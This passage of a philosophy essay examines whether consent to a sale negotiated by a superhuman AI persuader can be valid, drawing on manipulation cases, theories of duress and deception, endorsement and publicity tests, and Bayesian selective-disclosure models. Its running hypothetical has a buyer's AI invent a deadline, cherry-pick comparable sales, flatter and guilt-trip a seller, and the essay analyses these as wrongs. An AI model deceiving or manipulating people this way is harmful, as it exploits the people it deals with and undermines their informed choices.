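3. Plum is an ordinary child whose home and community trained him to reason in this way.
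4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that involves a more drastic change. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing and freely worked to become that way. Sally wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values and she sees no good reason to resist it, so she plans and carries out the murder. Many people think Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally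 is not responsible for killing George.

Someone who wanted to use these cases against superhuman persuaders could argue as follows:

1. Plum in Case 1 and Sally are not responsible for their decisions, although they reason and act on desires they have.
2. The target of a superhuman persuader does not differ from them in any way that matters.
3. A decision for which a person is not responsible is not valid consent.
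4. So no one can validly consent to a superhuman persuader.

Applied to consent, Pereboom's reasoning would rule out more than deals with superhuman persuaders. If nobody is responsible in Case 4, and consent requires responsibility, then no sale in a deterministic world is valid, however persuasive the buyer was. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that consent requires a less demanding kind of responsibility. Pereboom makes clear in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that he is discussing "basic desert" responsibility, which roughly means deserving blame or praise just for what one did. But to single out the superhuman persuader, we would still need to find something in Case 1 that is missing from ordinary life.

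Some philosophers deny that manipulated and ordinary choices differ in a way that matters to freedom. Frankfurt held that the origins of a person's motives make no difference to how freely he acts. As De Marco and Cyr explain, Michael McKenna starts with Case 4, where ordinary causes determine what Plum does, and reasons back to Case 1, where neuroscientists manipulate him. An open-minded person should start out undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. If the cases are alike, she should also be undecided about Case 1.

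Even if Plum is responsible, the neuroscientists might not be able to hold him to a contract. Suppose they pressed the button to make him sell them his house. One could blame Plum for a murder they had caused him to commit and still deny that they own the house. Responsibility may be necessary for valid consent, but it does not seem to be enough when the manipulator is the one relying on the consent.

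### Bypassing and the manipulator's plan

Most replies to Pereboom look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. On one view, manipulation removes responsibility when it bypasses a person's capacities to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. The psychologists did this to Sally. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) adds the case of Natalie, who undergoes much the same change because of an electromagnetic storm. Many people would excuse Natalie too, although nobody manipulated her.

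Bypassing does not always remove responsibility, though. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an extra urge to snack about once a day. He can always resist these urges, and gives in to them about 5 per cent of the time. It would be odd to hold him responsible for giving in to his ordinary urges but not to these.

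A conversation looks very different from what happened to Sally. The AI's remark about the roof affected the owner's price because she understood it, checked it and saw why it mattered. Buckareff argues that in Case 1 the intervention is so direct that Plum does not even act intentionally. He compares the case to one in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and then decides to produce the nerve impulses that carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to someone else. The owner, by contrast, hears the offer, makes up her mind and signs without anyone interfering with her brain. This difference matters more than whether the persuader is a machine, since Buckareff allows that a programmed device could intervene as the neurophysiologist does, on its designer's behalf.

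Turyn offers an account that fits conversation better. He argues that the neuroscientists leave Plum's ability to reason intact but "mask" it, as packaging keeps a glass from breaking while leaving it fragile. Masking comes in degrees. Someone under severe stress at work may snap at a colleague, who stops blaming him when she remembers the stress. A false deadline or forty claims in ten minutes could likewise keep the owner from using judgement that she still has. Turyn adds that a mask doesn't excuse someone who brought it on himself or negligently let it happen, so a defender of the sale might say that the owner should have asked for more time. Masking would at most explain why some conversations make consent doubtful, since a patient explanation of the roof doesn't mask the owner's judgement.

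Other philosophers think the manipulator's plan is what matters. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about. This would cover Case 2, where the neuroscientists finished their work before Plum had any capacities to bypass. But it also seems to cover a friend who suggests that Carl eat a chocolate bar, and every salesman who makes a sale. Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, denies that such plans matter when they concern only how a person comes into existence. In his view, if a couple conceived a child intending him to do a particular thing thirty years later, the child would be no less responsible for doing it. According to Pereboom, Fischer initially holds Plum responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where the manipulation is immediate.

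Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias give a more precise version of the idea that control matters. They trace an action to whichever earlier cause best predicts it across a range of changes in circumstances. An AI that adapts to everything the owner says could be such a cause. If the roof had been sound, the AI might have found another way to reach £380,000. Its target price would then predict the sale better than her own reasons did, and her price would not depend on her building in the way that the pupils' belief about primes depends on the proof.

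De Marco and Cyr have a good counterexample. A novice surgeon tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die, and others develop odd obsessions. His decision to operate was a poor predictor of what Nelida would do, yet she seems no more responsible for killing her neighbour than Sally was. This suggests that what someone did to the target matters more than how reliably they could have done it. A clumsy human buyer who happened to tell the right lie would have wronged the workshop owner just as much as the AI did.

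In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019), a professor tries to convince a student, Beth, to give up her hobbies and study all the time. When that fails, he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. A superhuman persuader might have convinced her by talk alone, but she would then probably remember what had changed her mind and could reconsider if her friends found a flaw in it.

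An afternoon's negotiation also changes a person much less than brainwashing does. The owner leaves with a lower estimate of her workshop's worth and perhaps some guilt, but her values are the same. In this respect she is more like Carl than Sally. But years of daily conversation with one system might resemble Case 3, where Plum's community shaped how he reasons.

### When argument itself intrudes

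A persuader may be able to take over someone's thinking without bypassing it. Robin McKenna reports a worry, which he traces to George Tsai and Ryan Davis, that even rational persuasion can be coercive, because the force of an argument is hard to separate from the power of the person making it. For example, a patient may accept an argument partly because her doctor made it.

A superhuman persuader could also intrude on the owner's intellectual autonomy, her ability to make up her own mind, by answering each of her doubts before she had worked out what was bothering her. Even if every answer were correct and she understood them all, she would have done little of the thinking herself.

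McKenna replies that it is not irrational to change one's mind in response to good arguments from an AI, and that hardly anyone can think through most issues without help. He suggests that people who think for themselves gain understanding rather than rationality. Missing out on that understanding is a real loss, but it probably does not invalidate consent. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, the owner has to understand that she is transferring her building, but need not have worked out for herself why the price is fair. People often sign contracts because a lawyer has explained why they should, though the important difference is that their lawyer is on their side.

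### What the view would cost

If no one could validly consent to a superhuman persuader, no one could make a binding bargain with one. In the earlier example of the one-line offer of £600,000, the owner wants to accept, and the AI has said nothing to change her mind. On the strict view, her acceptance would not transfer the workshop. A buyer who understood this would have little reason to make the offer, since the owner could reclaim the workshop after he had refitted it. The rule is meant to protect her from manipulation, but it would cost her £100,000 even though nobody had tried to manipulate her.

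The harm would grow as more people used such systems. If every serious buyer negotiated through one, the owner might have nobody to sell to. Pettit counts the freedom to own and trade property among the basic liberties of a free person, so a rule meant to protect her from domination would take away one of the freedoms that make domination worth opposing. A similar rule in medicine would prevent a patient from authorising an operation that a superhuman persuader had recommended, even if the persuader had explained the risks better than any doctor could.

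A defender of the view could let agreements stand when they plainly benefit the target. But then the benefit would justify the transfer instead of her consent. Someone else would also have to decide what was good for her, which competent adults usually resent. The defender could instead let only the target cancel, as the law lets children cancel many of their contracts. An owner who had been talked into selling her building could then keep a good deal and escape a bad one. But buyers would pay less for a building that she could take back, and the AI that had talked her into selling might be able to talk her out of cancelling.

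## The view that such consent can be free under certain conditions

A less strict view is that people can validly consent to a superhuman persuader under certain conditions. There is little about persuasion in theories of consent, but philosophers have worked out in some detail how threats and lies invalidate consent, and their work suggests what the conditions might be.

### Duress and legitimate complaints

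Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, argues against the natural view that a threat invalidates consent by making it less voluntary. Dougherty compares two cases in which a customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one, the customer tells the owner that unless she lets him in, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he says that he will spread false rumours, which would cost it the same amount. She can't afford the loss, so she gives in both times. The pressure on her is equal, but only the threat of slander invalidates her consent.

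Dougherty concludes that the validity of consent depends on whether the person giving it has a legitimate complaint. On his Complaint Principle, her consent is normally invalid if she gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, she can legitimately complain about this, and her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives. The last condition excludes complaints about other wrongs, such as a broken promise. If a customer had promised an owner never to threaten a boycott, but then threatened one to get her to let him in, he would wrong her by breaking his promise, but her consent would still be valid.

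The principle applies even without bad intentions. Dougherty imagines someone who knows that he will lose control and smash your glasses unless you let him pinch you. He warns you for your own good, not to control you, but your consent to the pinch is still invalid. By the same reasoning, a buyer could not defend a sale by pointing out that his AI had no intentions.

Dougherty considers only penalties for refusing, and only people with accurate beliefs about them. Most of what the AI did to the workshop owner falls outside these limits. The low bid and the forty claims did not penalize refusal. The appeal to the buyer's family comes closer to a penalty, since it made refusal feel worse, but a family is entitled to be disappointed, just as a customer is entitled to stay away.

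Dougherty suggests approaching dubious offers by asking whether the person would have a complaint against receiving them. One could extend this to persuasion by asking whether the owner has a legitimate complaint about how the AI changed her view of the deal. That seems the right question, but we can't use the principle to answer it without an account of what a persuader owes her.

### What the buyer has to disclose

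Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, give part of such an account. They distinguish what a person must understand to consent from what the other party must disclose to her. She may not need to understand much, even if the disclosure requirement is strict.

Bromwich and Millum were responding to an earlier paper in which Dougherty argued that we consent only to what we would still accept if we knew all its features. This view has difficulty with one of his own examples, in which Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's earlier view, Courtney's consent is invalid, even though Candace didn't know about the skis' history either. Bromwich and Millum add that the view would also invalidate many agreements that people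 merely come to regret.

They propose instead that deception invalidates consent by giving one person control over another's decision, as the osteopath had over Diego's. Candace had no such control over Courtney's decision, because she did not know about Stalin either.

The false deadline gave the AI this kind of control if the owner would otherwise have refused. The buyer could not defend the deal by saying that the owner was wavering and the lie only just tipped the balance. The philosopher Neil Manson has defended a view that might treat consent as valid despite such a lie, but Bromwich and Millum reply that a deceiver needs only enough influence to sway the decision.

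The list of cheap sales is harder to judge. Bromwich and Millum count withholding a decisive fact as deception when silence implies something false, as with the surgeon's incomplete list of side effects. Whether the AI's list implied something false depends on whether the owner expected a full account. But the AI's skill at reading people makes its position worse. A clumsy human buyer might not realise that the owner would refuse his offer if she heard about the two expensive sales, but an AI that had read her well would have good reason to think so. On their account, the party with such knowledge is in a position to control her.

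### Pressure from a third party

Suppose the buyer is a property firm that told the AI to negotiate, approved no tricks and never read the transcript. The firm might say that it did nothing improper and is entitled to rely on the owner's signature. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about coercion, namely whether consent given to one person is valid when someone else made the threat.

Millum (2013) argues in *Consent Under Pressure* that a powerful and illegitimate threat invalidates consent, whoever makes the threat. If a thug forces you to give $500 to a stranger, who knows nothing of the threat and saves the money, the stranger should give it back when you explain. But Millum thinks a person who receives invalid consent may sometimes act on it. In another case, a thug will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist can't stop him, and the woman asks for the tattoo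 as the lesser evil. Millum thinks the tattooist may go ahead if this is a reasonable joint decision, in which each takes the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, thinks the woman's consent to the tattoo is valid. He distinguishes consent that a recipient *obtains by* coercion from consent that coercion *merely motivates*. A recipient obtains consent by coercion if he takes part in the threat, exploits it, or denies the victim an easy way out. A tattooist who charged five times the usual price would be exploiting the threat, so the woman's consent to that price would be invalid. Her consent to the tattoo would also be invalid if the tattooist could have stopped the thug with a phone call but refused to make it.

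Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, explains such cases by saying that we always consent to one thing *rather than* another. A man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened him consents to paying rather than going unprotected, but not to paying rather than living without the threat. Which comparison matters depends on what the other party owes him. The bodyguard does not owe him a life without the threat, so the contract stands. The person who made the threat does owe him that, and so does a bodyguard in league with that person.

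The property firm probably can't use any of this to defend itself. Kiener defines a third party as someone who does not collaborate with the recipient, and an AI that negotiates for the firm is acting on its behalf. Not knowing about the tricks may not excuse the firm either, because Kiener does not think ignorance is always a defence. He describes a surgeon who fails to notice that a kidney donor's uncle is coercing her, although he should have noticed and could easily have got her out of it. Her consent is still invalid. A firm that could have read the transcript in ten minutes seems to be in much the same position as the surgeon.

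Third-party influence could come from a free valuation chatbot, run by an unrelated company, that has learned to talk down sellers' expectations because deals then close faster. A seller consults it and accepts a low price from a buyer who has never heard of it. If we treat the chatbot's influence like a threat, Millum's view implies that her consent was invalid and the buyer should normally undo the sale. Kiener's view implies that the sale stands unless the buyer took advantage of the influence or should have noticed it. Enoch's view would also let the sale stand, though he thinks an innocent recipient of coerced money ought to return it if the victim asks.

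The reasoning about threats only partly carries over to persuasion. Kiener considers only severe and illegitimate threats. Enoch observes that a threat makes an existing preference relevant but does not shape it. The man already preferred paying to being beaten. A persuader can change the preference itself. If the owner now prefers £380,000 to keeping her workshop, we can't assume that she did all along. The woman in the tattoo parlour can also explain her situation to the tattooist, but a manipulated seller may not know there is anything to explain. A buyer who suspects manipulation therefore can't settle the matter just by asking the seller whether she is happy to sell.

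Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that when a third party severely coerces someone, her consent is at most partially valid. Such consent weakens the recipient's duties to her without removing them, so he may act on it only if he also has a compelling reason, such as saving her life. Even if manipulation could make consent partially valid in the same way, this would not help a buyer much, because wanting a cheap workshop is not a compelling reason to override even a weakened duty.

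### Tarsney's test

These theories explain what is wrong with particular threats and lies, but a seller also needs a way to tell whether persuasion is legitimate. Tarsney (2024) proposes an endorsement test in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. Under this test, an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they are given all the relevant information and adequate time to think.

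Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people. People tolerate mild manipulation from each other partly because their abilities are roughly equal, which limits how much anyone can gain by it. His test is based on the effect on the target, so nobody has to decide what the AI believed or intended. It also relies on the target's own judgement. If the standard were instead what is actually good for people, an AI could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead them to the right conclusion about its safety. Tarsney does not want AI systems to make such decisions for us.

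To apply the test to the workshop sale, someone would have to show the owner a survey of the roof and all five comparable sales, tell her that there was no rival building, and give her perhaps a week to think. If she would then have endorsed selling for £460,000 but not £380,000, the AI led her astray. If she would have endorsed £380,000, perhaps because she wanted to retire and liked the family, it did not.

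The test makes sense of the roof, but it gives an odd result for the deadline if the informed owner would have endorsed selling at £380,000 anyway. The lie would then not count as manipulation, although Tarsney could still call it deceptive because it gave her a false belief about the rival building. It seems better to ask the informed owner to judge how the AI brought about the sale as well as the price.

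Bargaining also makes it hard to say what counts as relevant information. Suppose the buyer would have paid up to £550,000. If the owner had known this, she would not have endorsed selling for £500,000, even to a human who had told her only the truth. Almost any seller would hold out for more if she knew the buyer's limit. To avoid condemning nearly every bargain, we would have to exclude that limit from the relevant information, which means first deciding what negotiators may keep to themselves.

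Even without the limit, much depends on how complete the information is. In discussing deal-breakers, Bromwich and Millum similarly note that a person who would refuse after learning one unwelcome fact might accept if she also learned others that made up for it. The owner might refuse £380,000 after hearing about the expensive sales, then accept it after learning that a planned road would soon cut off her customers' parking. Showing her only the facts that favour a higher price would repeat the AI's mistake in the other direction.

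Tarsney discusses an easier way to apply the idea, which Evans and colleagues suggested in 2021. The owner could ask the AI whether she would change her mind if she researched the matter independently for a day. An AI trained never to state obvious falsehoods would have to give a useful answer. Tarsney replies that a capable system might discourage her from asking or give a misleading answer that was not strictly false, and that an unwary person might not think to ask.

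### Disclosing the influence

Another proposal, a publicity test, is to check whether an influence would still work if it were disclosed. The remark about the roof passes, since it would be just as persuasive if the AI added, "I mentioned the roof because it makes your building worth less." But the AI could not expect its list of sales to have the same effect if it added, "I left out two sales because they would have raised your price."

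An influence can "survive" disclosure in the sense that it still works or in the sense that the target still accepts it. The owner might object to an announced guilt trip and still feel just as guilty. Experiments can measure how well people resist influence they have been warned about. But an influence that is too strong for a warning to weaken isn't legitimate just because of its strength, so a test for valid consent should be based on what the target would accept.

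Many sellers would not mind if a buyer admitted to starting low to leave room to bargain, but fewer would accept being told that the AI chose £240,000 because that bid had lowered the prices of sellers like them the most. The disclosure would therefore have to include how the AI chose the bid, not just that it was low.

Tarsney's "extreme transparency" would supply some of this by requiring people who publish AI-generated content to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The owner could then read the buyer's instructions to the system. If he had written "get the lowest price you can", she would at least know that the system was trying to push the price down. But if the system had learned to flatter sellers during training, the prompt might not show it. The prompt might also include the most the buyer was willing to pay, which he could reasonably want to keep private.

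A developer could require its models to follow the publicity test, whatever a buyer wanted. Developers already publish general rules of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in its model rather than give it strict rules, because judgement can adapt to new situations. It thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation.

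The last of these reasons applies fairly well to negotiation. If an AI decided case by case whether to disclose a tactic, the buyer it represents would have an incentive to convince it that this seller did not need to know. A firm rule would remove that incentive and would be easier for an outsider to check. It would protect the seller only if the developer of the buyer's AI had adopted it and the buyer could not switch it off.

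### A right against manipulation

In 2025, Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation, which would fill the gap in Dougherty's principle. The workshop owner would then have a legitimate complaint about the selected sales or the guilt trip even if the AI had infringed no other right, and a court could ask whether she sold because of them.

A right to complain of manipulation still requires a definition of manipulation. One that covered everything philosophers have called manipulation might let the owner cancel because a buyer had complimented her garden, while one that covered only hidden tricks would miss guilt trips. A narrower rule for sales by AI could name particular practices, such as inventing a deadline or presenting selected sales as typical. This would give sellers and buyers fair warning, though a system that invents new tactics would soon find some not on the list.

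People can usually waive protections they do not want, and some sellers might enjoy a contest with a clever machine. But a seller's waiver of this right would have to meet whatever conditions we set for the sale. If a buyer's AI could persuade her to waive the right in the first minute of the conversation, she would be no better off than without it.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

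Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2021 that people should keep deliberation apart from competition. In the workshop sale, the AI mixed the two, because the owner was working out what her building was worth to her while talking to a system that gained if she settled on a lower figure.

To separate them, she could first decide what she wanted with the help of people or systems that had no stake in the price. She would then set a minimum, say what might change it, and leave the haggling to her own AI. The two systems could bluff and bid low freely. She would never hear an opening bid of £240,000, so it couldn't anchor her, and the buyer's AI couldn't flatter her because it would deal only with her AI.

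The arrangement requires the owner's representative to bargain about as well as the buyer's, though it need not be smarter than she is in every respect. A weak representative would lose much of what the separation was meant to protect. If only rich buyers could afford good representatives, owners might be safe from manipulation and still get bad prices.

A complete separation would also keep out useful information. The owner needed to know about her roof, and she learned about it from the buyer's AI. Her representative could pass on such claims after a surveyor had checked them, leaving out the compliments and the urgency. The representative would then have considerable power over her, because it would decide which of the buyer's points reached her and how they sounded. She would rely on its loyalty instead of her own resistance to persuasion, which is probably an improvement, but only if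 she has good reason to think it loyal.

### Advice, delay and withdrawal

Some simpler conditions need no new technology. The owner could have taken independent advice, and a surveyor or estate agent would probably have found the expensive sales. Waiting a week before signing would have exposed the deadline and given her time to check the forty claims. A right to withdraw for a short time afterwards would have helped if she noticed a problem only after the pressure had gone.

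An adviser is not independent if the buyer pays him or the buyer's AI recommended him. A week's delay does not help if the AI can ring her every evening, since it then has seven conversations in which to persuade her instead of one. There should therefore be no contact during the waiting period, apart from written answers to questions she asks through her adviser. The same should apply while she decides whether to withdraw.

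These conditions have drawbacks. A compulsory wait might lose the owner a good offer, because some buyers really do have another building to sign for at six o'clock. But a two-week right to withdraw is much less disruptive than an unlimited one, because the buyer can put off refitting the workshop until it ends. Someone who sells buildings for a living might reasonably waive the protection.

This package handles the one-line offer of £600,000 better than the strict view does. If the owner shows the offer to an estate agent, thinks about it for a week and accepts, she has really agreed to it, which the strict view would deny. The package also avoids the permissive view's implication that she alone is to blame if she does not check the market.

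### Manufactured approval

The obvious objection to any endorsement test is that a persuader good enough to get the owner to sell could also get her to approve of how it persuaded her. She might read the whole transcript, learn about every trick, and still conclude that the AI was right to use them because she would otherwise have let down a deserving family.

Bromwich and Millum's theory offers a partial answer. They hold that whether someone else controlled a decision depends on what happened up to the time it was made, so later approval can't make it less controlled. If the owner learns that there was no rival building and doesn't mind, she may agree to a new sale, but the old one is no more valid than before. On this view, her approval is at most evidence that nobody controlled her. An AI that manufactures her approval makes that evidence unreliable without making the sale valid.

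We still need better evidence. A defender of the test can say that the owner must give her approval under conditions the persuader does not control. Tarsney intends his semi-ideal conditions to be ones we could feasibly put people in, or at least approximate, to find out what they choose. But someone who has already talked to the AI would still be under its influence there. Full information would correct her beliefs about the deadline and the expensive sales, but might not remove her guilt or her trust in the AI.

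One remedy is for her to write down, before the talks, her minimum price, her reasons for it and what would change her mind, and to leave the note with her solicitor. If she later came down by £40,000 because of the roof, the solicitor could see that she had said this kind of reason would count. He could question her about it if she came down by another £80,000 because of a family she had never met. The note should not bind her, because people often change their minds for good reasons they did not foresee.

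Another remedy is for researchers to give the facts of the sale to owners of similar workshops who have never spoken to the AI, allow them plenty of time, and ask what price they would accept. If sellers who bargained with the AI consistently settled for far less, that would be good evidence that it was leading them astray. A developer could run this comparison before releasing the system. The comparison would show much less about any one sale, since this owner might really care more about families than most people do.

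Somebody also has to choose the information. Tarsney suggests defensive AI systems that would detect misleading statements and add the missing context, for example by attaching the two expensive sales to the buyer's list. He argues that these systems need not be agents with goals of their own, and that they could add a useful layer of defence even against more powerful systems that are agents. This is plausible for a list of sales, because finding an omission in public records takes less ability than inventing a persuasive case. It is less plausible for flattery, where there may be no missing fact to add.

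A change in what the owner values is even harder to detect. Suppose she had talked to the AI every day for two years, and it had gradually convinced her that old workshops should go to young families for whatever they could afford. Under semi-ideal conditions, with all the relevant information and a month to think, she might still endorse selling for £380,000, because those conditions do not restore her earlier values. Asking her to judge how the AI changed her may not help, because she would be using the values it had given her.

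If we let her earlier values decide, nobody could ever acquire a new ideal from a conversation. Enoch has argued in other work that a choice lacks one kind of autonomy if injustice played the wrong part in forming the preferences behind it. On that view, an investigator would examine the two years of conversations rather than her present opinion of them. The investigator would need the transcripts and would have to decide whether the AI had given her reasons or worn her down, which reopens the dispute over what manipulation is.

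An afternoon's negotiation is a much easier case, since it leaves the owner's values as they were. A surveyor can inspect the roof, and an estate agent can find the missing sales in a day or two. She can't have perfect conditions for her judgement, but she would come fairly close with a solicitor, a week without calls from the buyer and her own note from before the talks.

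## Whether telling only the truth is enough

The simplest way to protect the workshop owner is to forbid the AI from lying. The rule would have prevented the false deadline, and a developer could test compliance by checking the AI's claims against the facts. But it would have allowed the other five moves, and simple calculations show how much a persuader can do with only true statements.

The calculations use Bayes' rule to work out how far a rational person should change her mind. She multiplies the odds she gives a claim by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which measures its strength. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If she thinks a claim is as likely as not and then finds evidence with a ratio of 3, her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

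### A test that the seller designs

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a persuader can profit from persuading a perfectly rational person who knows the persuader's aim. Their example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for a sale. A buyer thinks a used machine has a 30 per cent chance of being good. She would gain £1,000 from a good machine and lose £1,000 on a bad one, so she buys only if she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent. Without more information, she does not buy.

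The seller doesn't know whether the machine is good either. He chooses an inspection, tells the buyer how it works, and has to report the result honestly. A perfect inspection would let him sell the 30 per cent of machines that are good. He does better with a lax one that passes every good machine and three in seven of the bad ones. Out of 100 machines, 30 good ones and 30 bad ones pass. A machine that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy it. Sales rise from 0 without an inspection to 60 per cent with this one, even though she knows that 70 per cent of the machines are bad and that the seller chose the inspection to sell as many as possible.

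The buyer's expected gain is zero, because the 30 good purchases cancel out the 30 bad ones. A perfect inspection would have earned her an average of £300 per machine. The seller can't sell any more machines, because if he passed more bad ones, a machine that passed would have less than a 50 per cent chance of being good and she would stop buying.

The result depends on the seller committing to the inspection and being unable to hide the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these conditions are realistic in cases such as registered drug trials and free trials of software. They also prove that the seller could not gain more by communicating with the same rational buyer in any other way, so nothing he said would raise sales above 60 per cent.

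The buyer could do better if she could commit herself too, like the house buyer in Schelling's example who made a bet with a third party. If she bound herself to buy only when she was 90 per cent sure, the seller's best inspection would pass one in 21 of the bad machines, and she would gain about £267 per machine on average. But she would have to refuse a machine that was 80 per cent likely to be good, even though a persuader could truthfully tell her that refusing it was against her interests.

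The buyer does worse if the seller can hide results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes the belief of a naive receiver, who assumes that the sender has disclosed every result, from that of a receiver who suspects that he has concealed some. Suppose the seller secretly runs the lax inspection up to three times on each machine, stops when it passes, and reports only the pass. If the runs are independent, about 81 per cent of bad machines pass at least once, and a machine that passes has only a 35 per cent chance of being good. A buyer who still believes the chance is 50 per cent loses an average of about £270 for every machine on offer, even though each machine she buys did pass.

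### Selected facts

Suppose twenty independent facts bear on whether a deal is good. Ten favour it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten oppose it equally strongly. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and hears all twenty should stay there. If a persuader instead tells her only the ten favourable facts, and she forgets that he selected them, she ends up about 98 per cent sure the deal is good, because ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58. Any one of these facts alone would move her only to 60 per cent. She weighs each fact correctly, and her only mistake is to treat the ten as a fair sample.

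If she knows there are twenty equally strong facts and that the persuader would have shown her every favourable one, she can infer that the other ten are unfavourable and go back to 50 per cent. Economists call the general version of this argument unravelling. It is also why firms could not gain by hiding prices from fully rational customers.

Real people draw this inference only partly. In an experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), one participant saw up to 50 true signals about a hidden value and could show at most one or three of them, depending on the version, to another participant, who had to guess the value. The first participant wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Guessers became more sceptical as the number of available signals grew, so they understood that they were seeing a selection. But their guesses were still too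 high in every version, even though they knew how many signals were available. Farina and colleagues note that outside the laboratory people often do not know how much evidence was available.

In Farina and colleagues' model, a receiver who is shown a fixed number of signals learns less from them as the pool they are chosen from becomes very large, and eventually learns nothing. With enough material, a persuader can find three facts that favor its case whatever the truth is. A human buyer might know of a dozen workshop sales, while an AI could search every sale in the country for the three that would worry this owner most. Some human senders also held back flattering signals when the true value was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, but an AI trained only to get low prices might not.

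In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this kind of selective reporting. In the model, scientists test whether a new treatment works better than an old one. It does, but some of their results point the other way by chance. A propagandist passes only those results to policy makers, who also hear directly from some of the scientists. The policy makers apply Bayes' rule to everything they receive but do not allow for the selection. In many runs, the scientists reach the truth while the policy makers become almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that misleading policy makers does not require fraud, and that fraud is often less effective than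 selection. The policy makers do better if they listen to more of the scientists.

Hearing from an opposing advocate can help too, but giving each side equal time may not be enough. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to property. Suppose one in five comparable workshops sells for £900,000 and the rest for £400,000, so the average is £500,000. If the owner's agent shows only expensive sales and the buyer's AI shows an equal number of cheap ones, someone who averages the prices she sees would estimate the average at £650,000.

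Cao and Sun propose tying each side's space to particular pieces of evidence in advance. Each advocate might get ten slots, each reserved for one sale before anyone knows its price, and would have to leave a slot empty if they withheld its sale. In a typical sample, the agent fills two slots and the AI fills eight, which brings the average back to £500,000. A court or an official panel could perhaps enforce such a rule, but in an ordinary negotiation nothing stops an advocate from replacing an unfavourable sale with a better one.

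### Withholding evidence as manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that people can manipulate by withholding evidence even when they sincerely believe their conclusion. In his example, Anna is defending her pro-choice view of abortion to Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to suppress such facts.

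Accounts of manipulation based on tracking reasons might excuse Anna if she is right, since Bob ends up believing what he has reason to believe, but Breakey thinks she still wrongs him. Bob has not agreed to hear an edited case, and Anna is more convincing because she seems frank. She also replaces his judgement of what the facts mean with her own, and any choices he bases on the resulting belief are less fully his. Her method fails Breakey's "sunlight test", his version of the publicity test.

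One could object that Bob is responsible for his beliefs and could have looked the facts up. Breakey replies that Bob doesn't know what he is missing, and that we don't excuse a liar because the victim could have checked. Another objection is that people tolerate jingles and attractive models in advertisements, which are less rational than anything Anna does. But people can correct for a jingle's influence by stepping back and thinking the matter over, while Bob can't correct for Anna's this way because it has affected the information he would reason from.

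Breakey exempts salespeople, politicians and others whose listeners should expect a one-sided case. The owner knows that the AI works for the buyer, so the exemption probably covers its list of low-priced sales. But Breakey also thinks that people can wrong each other when expectations are unclear, as when your best friend sells cars and you expect frank advice. The owner could be similarly misled once what the AI said about the roof has made it seem impartial. Breakey accepts lack of time as an excuse for leaving things out of a short discussion, but the AI couldn't use that excuse because it had all afternoon and made forty claims.

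The exemption is harder to defend when the persuader is superhuman. It assumes that listeners who expect a one-sided case can correct for what is missing, but participants in Farina and colleagues' experiment corrected too little even when they knew how much had been left out.

### Supplying the interpretation

A persuader may not need to control the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer an interpretation of data that everyone can see. An investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. At first, she assumes that the entrepreneur's chance of success has stayed the same throughout, and that before the first company every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This gives the next company a 57 per cent chance of success. The entrepreneur's backer then suggests that something changed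 after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80 per cent.

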